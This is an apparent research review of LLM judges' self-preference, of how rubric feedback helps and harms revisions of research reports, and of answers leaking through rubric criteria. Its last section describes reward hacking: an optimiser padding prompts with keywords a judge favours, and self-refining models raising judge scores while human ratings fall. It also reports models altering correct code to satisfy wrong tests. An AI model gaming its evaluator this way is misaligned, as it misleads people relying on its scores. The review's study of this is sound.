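GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also had by far the highest ratio. Both can be true because its code failed only 337 of roughly 5,800 tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures, which barely affects an accuracy calculated over nearly 70,000 verdicts. A judge that passed all of GPT-5's code would have been right about 94% of the time.

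For a revision loop, a model's false-pass rate on its own work matters more than the ratio. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5, but its ratio was much lower because it also missed many of the other models' failures. Either model would leave more than a third of its failed tests out of its feedback. These misses may partly explain why the models that saw the whole rubric in *REFINEBENCH* finished behind those that received a judge's verdicts.

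Self-preference is common among these judges but not universal, as some had ratios below 1. On LiveCodeBench these were Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 12B (0.97), though neither result was clearly different from 1. On IFEval, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was below 1, at 0.98. On HealthBench, five judges were below 1. The clearest cases were Llama 4 Maverick (0.71), Llama 4 Scout (0.80) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90), which overlooked other models' faults more often than their own.

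A judge with a low ratio can still be inaccurate. Qwen3 235B rarely passed code that failed a test, but only 65% of its judgments were correct. Combined with the counts of failed tests, this implies that it marked as failed nearly half of the tests that the code passed. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 did this for about 3%. A model that followed Qwen's feedback would spend most of its time repairing working code.

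### Why objective criteria don't remove the bias

A judge can show apparent self-preference even when a criterion has a definite answer, because it still has to work out that answer. In the LiveCodeBench experiment, the judge had to predict the result of a test by reading the code. A model that misunderstood a special case while writing the code could easily misunderstand it again while checking, which would produce a high ratio even if the model had no tendency to favour its own work.

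Another explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping answers by how often the 12 judges had misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. In the easiest group that included tests GPT-5's own code had failed, it marked none of those failures as passes. When they compared GPT-5's code with Claude Sonnet 4.5's on tests that both had failed, the ratio was about 5.5. Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the ratio of 20, but not all of it.

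Recognition may also play a role. The researchers asked nine open-weight judges to guess whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own answers and 0.72 when they didn't. This correlation doesn't show that recognition caused the difference, since an answer that looks familiar may also contain familiar mistakes.

An Anthropic product has a model grade an agent's work in a fresh context window, but these results suggest that this isn't enough to make the model an independent judge. The judges in this study also saw each answer in a separate request, and they were still biased. Using a model closely related to the writer may not help much either. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for code by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as for code by unrelated models. Where a program can run the tests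 or count the commas, it should, because it doesn't have this bias.

On HealthBench the ratios were smaller, at 1.54 for GPT-5. Even so, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B nearly 11. Self-preference was somewhat stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. These figures are less certain than those from the other two benchmarks because the reference was a vote of language models, so any mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

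### More reasoning and more judges

Extra reasoning made judges more accurate without making them fairer. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% with reasoning, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. Perhaps reasoning helped it find other models' faults more than its own. GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5 to 1.7 at every level of reasoning effort, with wide margins of error. Pombal and colleagues ran this test only on IFEval, so the results don't show whether more reasoning would help GPT-5 find the bugs it missed in its own code.

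A majority vote by a panel of five models from different families helped more. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio on GPT-5's code was 20 when GPT-5 judged alone and 4.2 when the panel judged. Ratios also fell for three of the other four members. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant.

The paper attributes the benefit mainly to having accurate judges on the panel, but its supporting regression is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the panel's ratio, and that average was higher when the members were more accurate. This is consistent with GPT-5 being both the most accurate judge and the most self-preferring.

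A panel can outvote a mistake only if most of its members don't make it. Even on criteria that every model's answer had failed, the five judges agreed with one another more than chance would predict, which means they shared false passes. Rao and Callison-Burch found much stronger overlap on criteria with graded levels. On the items where Jev, one of the decision models, was most confident in a wrong verdict, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their mistakes had been independent. No panel in their study was significantly more accurate than its best member.

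Human raters disagreed on many items, which could explain some of this overlap, but the judges also repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous. Jev works very differently from a language model that writes out its reasoning, so a new design or vendor doesn't guarantee new strengths. A developer choosing a second judge should check that it catches faults the first one misses.

### Whether checklists make judging more accurate

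All of these studies measure how well a judge applies the criteria it is given. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether having a checklist helps at all. They ran eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, with and without checklists. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways, and each judge evaluated every item ten times.

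One task was to choose the better answer in each of 885 human-labelled pairs. Most judges did worst with no checklist. The researchers also tried giving a judge a checklist only when its ten unaided verdicts were not unanimous. This selective approach made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type.

On the other task, scoring single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively brought no significant improvement in any combination. No method of writing checklists was best for every judge on either task.

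This result is discouraging because scoring a single answer is closer to what happens in a revision loop. However, the test had only 250 answers, and the human experts agreed only moderately on the scores, which limits how closely any judge could match them. Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many checklist items that didn't help predict the human scores still overlapped with criteria people had written, so some of these items may have identified real requirements that the experts weighed inconsistently.

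Whatever a checklist does for accuracy, a revision loop still needs one to tell the model what to change.

### Finding errors and correcting them

A model that knows which criterion it failed may still have to work out where in its answer the error lies. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, with the first mistake in each marked. In one solution, the model drops a word from the list halfway through. The mistakes were easy for people to see, and annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on four of the five kinds of puzzle.

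Models were surprisingly poor at locating mistakes in step-by-step solutions. GPT-4 did best, identifying the step with the mistake, or correctly reporting that there was none, 52.9% of the time. Checking each step separately produced more false alarms on flawless solutions than checking the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check gives the model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. A long rubric carries the same risk because it also requires many checks.

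They then gave PaLM 2 the true location of each mistake and had it redo that step and continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. It also made up to 11% of the right answers wrong, which can happen because some solutions reach the right answer despite a faulty step. With a randomly chosen location, the model corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

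Knowing a mistake's location helped, but most wrong answers stayed wrong, so "can correct" in the paper's title somewhat overstates the result. In simulations where some locations were wrong, the share of wrong answers corrected exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. Even with perfect locations, the method can lower overall accuracy. On a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that it would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

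Knowing where an error is can help a model correct it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model had up to three tries to correct its wrong solutions and succeeded 16.9% of the time when nothing marked the errors. It did better when the suspicious parts were marked, and precise marks helped sooner. On its first try, the model corrected 11.4% of the solutions when individual words or word fragments were marked, compared with 8.9% when whole paragraphs were. This suggests that a judge should quote the faulty passage as well as name the failed criterion, although the experiment didn't use rubrics.

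*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) also treats locating the error as the main obstacle, but takes this claim from Tyen and colleagues without testing it. Its experiments start from a known wrong step and measure whether changing the label on that step gets the model to correct it openly. A practical system would still need another way to find that step.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and the Claude model only 10%, yet Claude corrected slightly more of its errors when asked to try again. Evidently, a model can correct a wrong answer without first reporting that it was wrong. The detection rates are hard to interpret without each model's false-alarm rate, because a model that called every answer wrong would detect every error.

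## What a revision breaks while it repairs the failed criteria

Even when the feedback is accurate, a model can fix every fault the judge identifies but damage other parts of the answer. If Belle's second draft gained a paragraph on damages but lost the one on specific performance, it would meet no more criteria than the first. The trade-off between recovery and harm therefore occurs within a single answer as well as across a set of answers. It matters most for long research reports, which may already meet a dozen or more criteria that the feedback doesn't cover.

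### Counting repairs and losses

Chen and colleagues measure both sides of the trade-off in Mr Dre, their test suite for research agents. Write $s_{i,t}$ for the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on criterion $i$ in draft $t$, and $F_{t-1}$ for the set of failed criteria in the feedback on the previous draft. Then

$$\text{incorporation rate} = \frac{|\{i \in F_{t-1} : s_{i,t} = 1\}|}{|F_{t-1}|}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0 \text{ and } s_{i,t} < s_{i,t-1}\}|}{|\{i : s_{i,t-1} > 0\}|}$$

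These versions apply to criteria that describe something good. For a criterion with a negative weight, the ideal score is 0 and a higher score counts as a break.

The break rate counts partial losses, such as a criterion falling from 1 to 0.5, but the incorporation rate leaves out partial repairs, such as a rise from 0 to 0.5. The two rates therefore make revision look somewhat worse than it is. The rubric score, which Chen and colleagues call coverage, is a useful check because it weights half-point gains and losses equally.

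*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, the study behind Research Gap Inference, borrows both measures and changes them. Its judge marks each criterion only as met or failed, which gives

$$\text{incorporation rate} = \frac{\text{criteria that go from failed to met}}{\text{criteria failed before}}$$

$$\text{break rate} = \frac{\text{criteria that go from met to failed}}{\text{criteria met before}}$$

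This break rate doesn't rise when a revised report covers a point less fully but still passes the criterion. The incorporation rate is calculated over every failed criterion, whether or not the feedback mentioned it. An agent that fixed the one failed criterion mentioned in its feedback and left nine others failing would score 100% in Mr Dre and 10% here, so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly.

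### What one request costs

Chen and colleagues published Mr Dre in January 2026. For the main test, they ran five research agents on 266 questions from three datasets. In separate runs, each agent revised its first report in response to a request based on one randomly chosen failed criterion, a request about formatting, or a bare instruction to reflect on the report and revise it. The table's figures are percentages, except the change in coverage, which is in points and averaged across the three datasets.

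| Agent | Named criterion met | Change in coverage | Break rate, named criterion | Break rate, formatting | Break rate, reflection | Average break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6 | −5.9 | 29.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 19.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6 | −10.1 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0 | −8.5 | 38.6 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
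| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2 | −5.0 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 21.5 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | +0.3 | 23.5 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 16.3 |

In the runs with a named criterion (the first two columns of results), the agents met more than 90% of the requests but did worse on about 31% of the criteria they had already covered. Coverage fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of agent and dataset. DR Tulu, an open model trained to write research reports, was the only agent whose coverage stayed roughly the same.

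The paper's abstract gives a lower range for the damage, 16% to 28%. Those figures are each agent's average over the three kinds of feedback, as in the last column. Two of the three kinds don't ask for any particular content, so the 31% is the relevant number for rubric-guided refinement.

Coverage falls even when agents do nearly everything that users ask, because revisions also lower scores on criteria the first report covered. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria, the first report covers 12, and the feedback names one of the other eight. On average, the revision gains about 0.9 of a criterion on the target and lowers the score on about 3.7 of the 12. Coverage would fall by about 14 points if those 3.7 criteria lost all their credit, or by about 5 if they lost half. The average fall across the five agents was about 6 points, so many of the losses were probably partial, or unrequested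 gains offset some of them.

By the same arithmetic, sending several failures at once is better, because every revision puts all 12 covered criteria at risk no matter how many failures it repairs. At the same rates, a message naming all eight failures would repair about 7.4 criteria and break the same 3.7. The agents did better than that, because naming more failures in one message also lowered the break rate.

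Some of these breaks could be judging errors. Two authors reviewed 30 apparent breaks and agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on the earlier reports and 97% of those on the revised ones, so judging errors seem to explain few of the losses. The sample is small, though, and the reviewers could see the verdicts they were checking.

Agents lost content even when the request had nothing to do with content. One user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about Palantir, the data company. The revised article had punchier sentences but dropped a whole paragraph of the company's background. Across the five agents, revisions for formatting requests broke about 21% of covered criteria.

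Chen and colleagues also tried a stronger agent, based on OpenAI's o3, on ten questions. It met the named criterion in eight of the ten reports, but broke 19% of the covered criteria and lost 11 points of coverage. Ten questions are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the results give no sign that the stronger model solved the problem.

### Earlier repairs and citations

A longer experiment had agents write four reports per question, with one more failure named each round. It used 75 questions on which every agent's first report had failed at least four criteria. The agents kept meeting about 90% of the latest requests, but they undid some of their earlier repairs. Sonar's second report met 90% of the criteria named so far, but its fourth met only 66%, even though the earlier requests were still in its context.

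Over successive rounds, the average break rate for OpenAI's agent, LangChain's agent and DR Tulu fell from 33% to 21%, and their coverage rose gradually. Sonar and Tongyi kept breaking criteria at a high rate and made little or no progress. Chen and colleagues compared each agent with a hypothetical one that met every request and broke nothing. By the fourth report, the real agents trailed it by 9 points (OpenAI) to 26 points (Sonar).

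A revision can also weaken a report in ways its rubric doesn't measure. Chen and colleagues separately measured citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports. After feedback on one criterion, this share fell by 4 to 27 points for all four agents that cite sources, on every dataset. The average number of supported claims in a report from OpenAI's agent fell from 20.6 to 11.4.

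The cause varied from agent to agent. Sonar left citations out of 68% of its reports entirely after the instruction to reflect. In another example, a report on DeepSeek's models cited its sources throughout the text and listed 34 of them. A user asked for more on one model's creative work and its training for specialised fields. The new version listed 20 sources and no longer marked which claims came from which. It may well have covered what the user wanted, but a reader would find it much harder to check.

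### Gains that fade after the first round

The Research Gap Inference study found larger gains with feedback that covered two or three broad research themes instead of one missing item. The researchers ran three models inside LangChain's system on 50 tasks with 1,998 criteria in total. Each model wrote a first report and then revised it twice with feedback. In a separate run, each model revised its first report after being told only to reflect.

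| Model | Revision | Score before and after | Criteria gained | Criteria lost | Incorporation rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reflection | 37.8 → 40.2 | 174 | 112 | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | First feedback | 37.8 → 53.1 | 393 | 126 | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Second feedback | 53.1 → 54.5 | 237 | 211 | 27.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reflection | 44.8 → 44.9 | 158 | 145 | 15.6% | 14.7% |
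| GPT-4.1 | First feedback | 44.8 → 56.2 | 374 | 166 | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Second feedback | 56.2 → 51.2 | 219 | 281 | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reflection | 57.2 → 56.7 | 199 | 198 | 26.2% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | First feedback | 57.2 → 65.4 | 301 | 166 | 39.6% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Second feedback | 65.4 → 69.4 | 197 | 123 | 31.5% | 9.0% |

The first round of feedback raised the weighted rubric score by 8 to 15 points. In the second round, GPT-4.1 lost 5 points, GPT-4.1-mini gained about 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained another 4.

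In the first round, the models repaired 59% to 64% of the failed criteria on breadth and depth of analysis but only 28% to 33% of the factual ones. The factual criteria still accounted for more of the total gain because the rubrics contained far more of them. An agent can often satisfy a criterion about analysis by adding a discussion, but it has to find the right source to satisfy a factual one. On finance tasks, which often called for exact figures from company filings, the models repaired 21% to 25% of all failed criteria.

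Revisions lost information whether they improved a report or made it worse. The deepfake report that received the advice about legislative texts rose from 50 to 79 points but dropped a statistic on harm to women. The revised report on CME Group's finances did worse than the original. It lacked one quarter's cash flow, replaced a correct figure for net income with a wrong one, and left a $500 million note out of the company's debts.

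GPT-4.1 went from a net gain of 208 criteria in the first round to a net loss of 62 in the second, for two reasons. It started the second round with fewer failed criteria to repair and more met ones to break. It also repaired a smaller share of the failed criteria and broke a larger share of the met ones. At its first-round rates, it would still have gained a net 96 criteria in the second round. The change in the number of failed and met criteria therefore explains about two-fifths of the drop, and the worse rates explain the rest.

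The break-even formula for whole answers also applies to criteria. With GPT-4.1's second-round rates, the break-even point is 27.2 / (27.2 + 23.6), or about 54% of criteria met. Its report met 60%, so another revision was likely to break more criteria than it repaired. DeepSeek's break-even point was about 78%, and its report met 69%. The two models repaired similar shares of their failures, so the difference in break rate explains most of the gap between their break-even points.

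The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in the second round had averaged 45 points beforehand, and those that got worse had averaged 66. The researchers conclude that a further revision helps mainly when a report has a lot left to fix. That is plausible and fits the break-even arithmetic, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. If a report's score varies from one rewrite to the next, an unusually good or bad second report will tend to be followed by one closer to the average for that task, even if the feedback does nothing.

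### Revising with no feedback at all

When told to reflect, the models began meeting about as many criteria as they stopped meeting. DeepSeek gained 199 and lost 198. An agent that discarded its report and wrote a new one of the same average quality would also gain and lose criteria about equally, so the revisions look more like second attempts than corrections. The models also did more work. DeepSeek ran 32 searches per report instead of 23 and wrote about 8,200 words instead of 5,800, but its score fell by half a point.

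*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It compared self-revision with asking the model again, over ten runs each. For four of five models the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the fifth did slightly worse when it revised. Human annotators improved from 83% to 88% correct under the same conditions. These were older models and short questions, so the results are only weak evidence about research reports.

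In the Research Gap Inference study, revised reports lost about as many previously met criteria with feedback as without it. GPT-4.1-mini lost 126 after the first feedback and 112 after reflection without feedback, while DeepSeek lost fewer with feedback. These losses seem to come from redoing the report, with or without feedback.

Mr Dre reports the opposite result. LangChain's agent broke 8.5% of the criteria it had already covered after reflection, but 38.6% after a request about a single criterion. Both studies ran this system with GPT-4.1-mini as the main model. The system writes a new report from scratch after either kind of feedback, so full rewriting can't be the whole explanation for the broken criteria.

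A narrow request may do more damage because an agent that plans its research around one missing topic could end up with a report about that topic, while an agent given no topic plans for the original question again. Claim counts give this some support. Reports from LangChain's agent contained about 11 more claims after reflection but only about 2 more after a request about one criterion, so the new material must have replaced something else. Narrowness would also explain why broader feedback did less damage, both in the Research Gap Inference study and in Mr Dre's runs with several named failures. Other differences between the studies could also contribute, including the instruction in one of them to keep whatever remains valid.

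### Whether full rewriting is to blame

The Research Gap Inference study attributes the losses to full rewriting. In the second round of feedback, the models that kept more of their earlier text broke fewer criteria. But three models are a very small sample, and they differ in other ways. DeepSeek's reports were more than three times as long as GPT-4.1's and drew on several times as many searches. DeepSeek's advantage also didn't hold after reflection, when it broke slightly more criteria than GPT-4.1 did. Chen and colleagues, for their part, say they don't yet understand the causes.

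A fairer comparison gives the same model the same draft and evidence, and varies the form of the revision. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) did this for short answers to questions about long conversations. In one condition, the model rewrote the whole answer. In the other, it proposed up to three replacements of exact phrases, which a program applied, leaving the rest unchanged. Answers revised by phrase replacement scored 0.8 points higher on word overlap with the reference answers, but the effect on a model judge's ratings was too uncertain to show which condition did better. The benefit is small, though short answers contain little that a rewrite could lose. The two conditions also had different instructions and different limits on added words.

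*Reviser* (2026) makes a similar comparison with very small models, training some to edit a text and others to rewrite it, using the same data. The editing models scored higher overall on a standard test, mainly because the rewriting models changed wording they should have kept when removing bias from a sentence. The rewriting models were better at correcting grammar in one of the tests.

Models differ greatly in how much they break when they rewrite something. In *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026), models had to change a setting in a configuration file by writing out the whole file again. A weaker model made unwanted changes elsewhere in 97.6% of cases, while a version of Claude Sonnet reproduced the rest of the file faithfully 97.6% of the time. Having the models write only the differences worked worse, because those edits almost never applied correctly. The edit always worked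 when the model stated the new value and a program changed the file.

Giving an agent editing tools isn't enough to make it edit locally. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make a change to a document and then reverse it, ten times over, and compared the result with the original. Four GPT models did this both by writing out whole files and by using tools to read files, write files and run code. They lost about 6 points more of the content on average with the tools, but they mostly used them to write whole files, so we can infer little from the experiment about what local edits would have achieved.

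Newer models may also be much better at preserving what they have already done, at least in short texts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, gave 19 models up to eight revisions to satisfy requirements such as an exact word count with certain phrases included. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and a draft succeeded only if it met all the requirements at once. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while 12 smaller models averaged 39%. When models failed, it was often because they returned an earlier draft word for word, not because they rewrote too much. These results don't show that the best models could preserve a 5,000-word report with dozens of sources, but results from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are weak evidence that they can't.

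In other cases the rubric is at fault, and no editing method would help. *RubricRefine* traced 62 cases in which its loop replaced a correct software call with a wrong one, usually because the rubric required too much. For example, a user had earlier changed a registration and now wanted to cancel it. The rubric, written from the whole conversation, marked the correct cancellation as a failure and steered the model towards changing the registration again. In 69% of the 62 cases, the rubric led the model to choose the wrong tool.

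For research reports, a direct test would start from the same first reports and the same feedback and vary only the method of revision. One group of agents would repeat the full research cycle. Another would keep the existing research, search only for what the feedback asks for, and rewrite the whole report. A third would write only the changed passages, and a program would insert them. A fourth would repeat the full cycle with no feedback. The separate reviser in Mr Dre comes closest to this test, but Chen and colleagues changed both the model and the method, so either change could explain the reviser's lower break rate.

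Comparing the first and fourth groups would show how much damage feedback adds to that of an ordinary second attempt. If the second group broke far fewer criteria than the first, repeating the research would be the main problem, and agents could still rewrite whole reports as long as they kept their notes. If only the third group did well, the loss would come from writing the text out again. The judge would have to check the citations as well as the rubric criteria, because a method could preserve every point the report covered but lose the sources for those points.

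## Whether a higher rubric score means a more correct answer

A revised draft can score higher on its rubric even though the model hasn't worked out any more of the answer for itself. A criterion may contain the answer, the rubric may leave out part of what a correct answer needs, or the draft may have changed in ways the judge favors without becoming more correct. Checking against an answer key can catch a wrong answer that the judge rated highly, but it can't show that the model copied the answer from a criterion, because a copied answer is still correct.

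### When a criterion contains the answer

In *REFINEBENCH*, the rubric for the ecology problem leaks the answer. The problem lists eight options, each combining a defence such as mimicry or camouflage with two species and a trait, and asks which three are entirely correct. One correct option pairs a passionflower, whose leaves mimic butterfly eggs, with an ant whose venom mimics a hormone. One of the six criteria is that the response chose only the valid options, which the criterion lists as "1, 4, and 8". Lee and colleagues pass failed criteria to the model almost word for word, so a model that first answered 1, 3 and 8 could replace 3 with 4 without learning why option 4 is correct.

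In the probability problem, a marble starts at bin 0 and jumps at random along an endless row of bins. Each extra bin of distance makes a jump a third as likely. A torch at bin 2024 melts the marble, and a portal at bin 2025 lets it escape. The question is how likely the marble is to escape, given that it eventually either melts or escapes. The answer is 3/10, but none of the seven criteria contains that number.

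One criterion does name the key step, which is to see that the chance of escape is constant on each side of the two special bins. Call it $a$ for every bin up to 2023 and $b$ for every bin from 2026 onwards. From bin 2023, the marble jumps backwards half the time, reaches the portal with probability 1/9, and clears both special bins with probability 1/18. Similar reasoning applies from bin 2026, which gives

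$$a = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{b}{18}, \qquad b = \frac{b}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{a}{18}$$

and so $a = 3/10$. A model that receives this criterion still has to write and solve the equations, but it no longer needs the idea that makes them possible.

Lee and colleagues print ten problems in full, each from a different field.

| Problem | What the criteria reveal | How they treat the final answer |
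|---|---|---|
| Ecology | The answer | State it |
| Probability | A key step | Ask for it without stating it |
| Statistics (six true-or-false claims) | A useful construction and a theorem | Ask for the six verdicts without stating them |
| Computer science (a program's running time) | The main shortcuts | Check the steps, not the total |
| Physics (a telescope's exposure time) | Most of the method | Check the steps, not the total |
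| Chemistry (an unknown compound) | How to use the clues | Don't check it |
| Engineering (radio signals) | Little beyond the question | Don't check it |
| Chess (who played White) | Nothing | Ask for the name without stating it |
| Law (Belle's remedies) | The expected arguments and some conclusions | No single answer |
| Sociology | Some expected conclusions | No single answer |

Only the ecology rubric states a final answer, but most of the others reveal a step or conclusion the model was supposed to find. These rubrics are illustrations, not a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common leakage is across the 1,000 problems. Some of the leakage probably comes from how Lee and colleagues had models write the criteria. Their prompt asked for very specific items, such as whether a response reaches a particular intermediate conclusion, and it is hard to write such an item without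 revealing the conclusion.

A rubric's author might want to include the answer so that the judge doesn't have to work it out. GPT-4.1 judges without a reference answer, so to grade the chess problem it has to identify Magnus Carlsen as White, either from memory or from the moves. In the ecology problem, the criterion supplies the answer, which makes the verdict more reliable but means the feedback gives away more of the answer. A developer can avoid this trade-off by showing the judge the answer and removing it from the feedback sent to the model that revises.

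Jiang and colleagues did this in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*. For multiplication problems, they also masked the partial products, because a model given those would only have to add them up. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) describes a similar procedure but defines leakage as explicitly revealing the correct answer, so the hint about the marble would not count.

Feedback writers may also leak more when they have the answer. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) reports an audit in which a separate model checked feedback on mathematics problems and linguistic puzzles for leaks. Models that wrote feedback without access to the answer or solution leaked less, although the differences appeared mostly in smaller models.

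Leakage is a particular worry when the rubric comes from a worked solution. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 solve each problem, discarded the solutions with wrong final answers, and had it write criteria from the rest. Some criteria check intermediate and final results. The researchers report that models reason better at test time when they revise against failed criteria. But if a failed criterion contains the result, a correct revised answer doesn't show whether the model derived the result or copied it.

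Analysing results with and without the leaking feedback can show how much leakage matters. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) does this for human learners. The main conclusion held either way, but two of the five significant differences between feedback designs disappeared when the researchers excluded feedback that gave away the answer. Leakage may have produced those two differences, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect them.

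### Why leakage can still be useful

A user who supplies a correct criterion wants the model to follow it. If Belle's lawyer tells an assistant to use Tim's $150,000 offer as the market value, the lawyer wants that figure in the next draft and doesn't care whether the assistant would have thought of it. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the most helpful feedback on planted errors contained the fix itself. Leakage undermines the claim that a model reasons better after feedback, but not the claim that feedback is useful.

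This defence works only if the criterion is right, because models often follow wrong ones. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest models it tested altered correct programs to satisfy incorrect test cases.

The user also has to know the criterion in advance. Someone who already knew that the answer was 1, 4 and 8 would have no reason to ask the ecology question. Most *REFINEBENCH* criteria come from reference answers that an ordinary user wouldn't have, so the benchmark may overstate how much users would gain from criteria they could write themselves. The problem is smaller when the rubric comes from something the user already has, such as a firm's guidelines or the documentation for a software tool.

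### What the rubric leaves out

The chemistry rubric in *REFINEBENCH* never checks the final structure, and the engineering rubric also has a gap. In the engineering problem, two antennas send a pair of symbols in one time slot and a transformed version of the pair in the next. The criteria check how the response turns bits into symbols, which symbols form the first pair, and how it applies a rotation and the channel's effect, but not the transformation between the two slots. A response could therefore get the whole second slot wrong and still meet every criterion.

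The reference answer is also flawed, because its final line gives different symbols for the second slot than its working does. A program that compared responses with that line would reject a correct one, so an answer key isn't a reliable check on a rubric unless someone has verified the key.

Lee and colleagues compared rubric scores with correctness once, using Gemini 2.5 Pro's first drafts on problems with a single right answer. Drafts with the right answer tended to meet more of the criteria, while drafts with wrong answers still earned partial credit. This is decent evidence that the rubrics measure something relevant to correctness.

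However, the model writes its first draft before seeing any criteria. A student who covers every step without seeing the marking scheme gives better evidence of understanding than one who does so after reading it. The relationship between score and correctness could easily weaken once the model revises to meet the criteria, and the comparison doesn't test whether it does.

Automatically written rubrics seem especially likely to have gaps. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) labels a gap "Missing Criteria" when a task implies a checkable requirement that no criterion lets a grader assess. In *Rubricon*'s tests, a model asked to extend a generated rubric added 33% to 60% more criteria on the first pass, depending on the benchmark, and another 26% to 41% on a later pass.

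A model asked to add criteria will usually add some, so those percentages don't measure how many important requirements were missing. But pruning removed far fewer criteria than the model had added, and the rubrics' agreement with expert-written ones rose by 17.6% after two rounds, so at least some of the additions probably filled real gaps.

Software gives a clearer example, because tests can serve as criteria and a program can check without error whether they pass. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 test programs in a well-known suite that its developer had used. On *SpecBench*'s own tests, it passed 97.8% of those for individual language features but only 83.3% of a larger set that covered more of the specification.

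Nearly all the difference came from programs that a compiler should reject. For instance, the compiler accepted a function call with too many arguments and a "break" statement outside any loop. The original suite had checked only that valid programs ran correctly. Nobody had cheated, and more revision against the same suite wouldn't have revealed these faults. Research agents have a similar problem when their citations get worse during revision but the rubric covers only the report's content.

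### When a draft comes to suit the judge

A model can also learn to raise its score without achieving what the score is supposed to represent, which researchers call reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that found its judge gave higher scores for certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, and the scores rose although the boilerplate added no substance.

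In an early study, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could happen during self-refinement, with no training and no instruction to please the judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

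Three human raters scored each version using the same rubric. They had humanities degrees or taught humanities subjects, and no rater saw two versions from the same run. GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell at the end. Only for grammar and punctuation did both sets of scores keep rising together. GPT-4 also scored too generously, but by a smaller margin, and the human scores for its later essays rose.

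The gap also depended on how much of the earlier exchange the judge and the author could see. Pan and colleagues showed each of them either one or three earlier rounds. With GPT-3.5, the gap was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. An "offline" judge, the same model without access to the earlier exchange, also scored each essay, and its scores stayed close to the human ones.

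Pan and colleagues suspect that the judge and author misread the rubric in the same ways, so the author's revisions follow mistakes that the judge also makes. The offline judge is evidence against this, because it was the same model and should have misread the rubric in the same ways. A simpler explanation is that seeing its earlier scores and advice biases the judge towards rating the next draft higher. But that doesn't explain why giving the judge and author unequal histories helped, since the judge could still see at least one earlier round.

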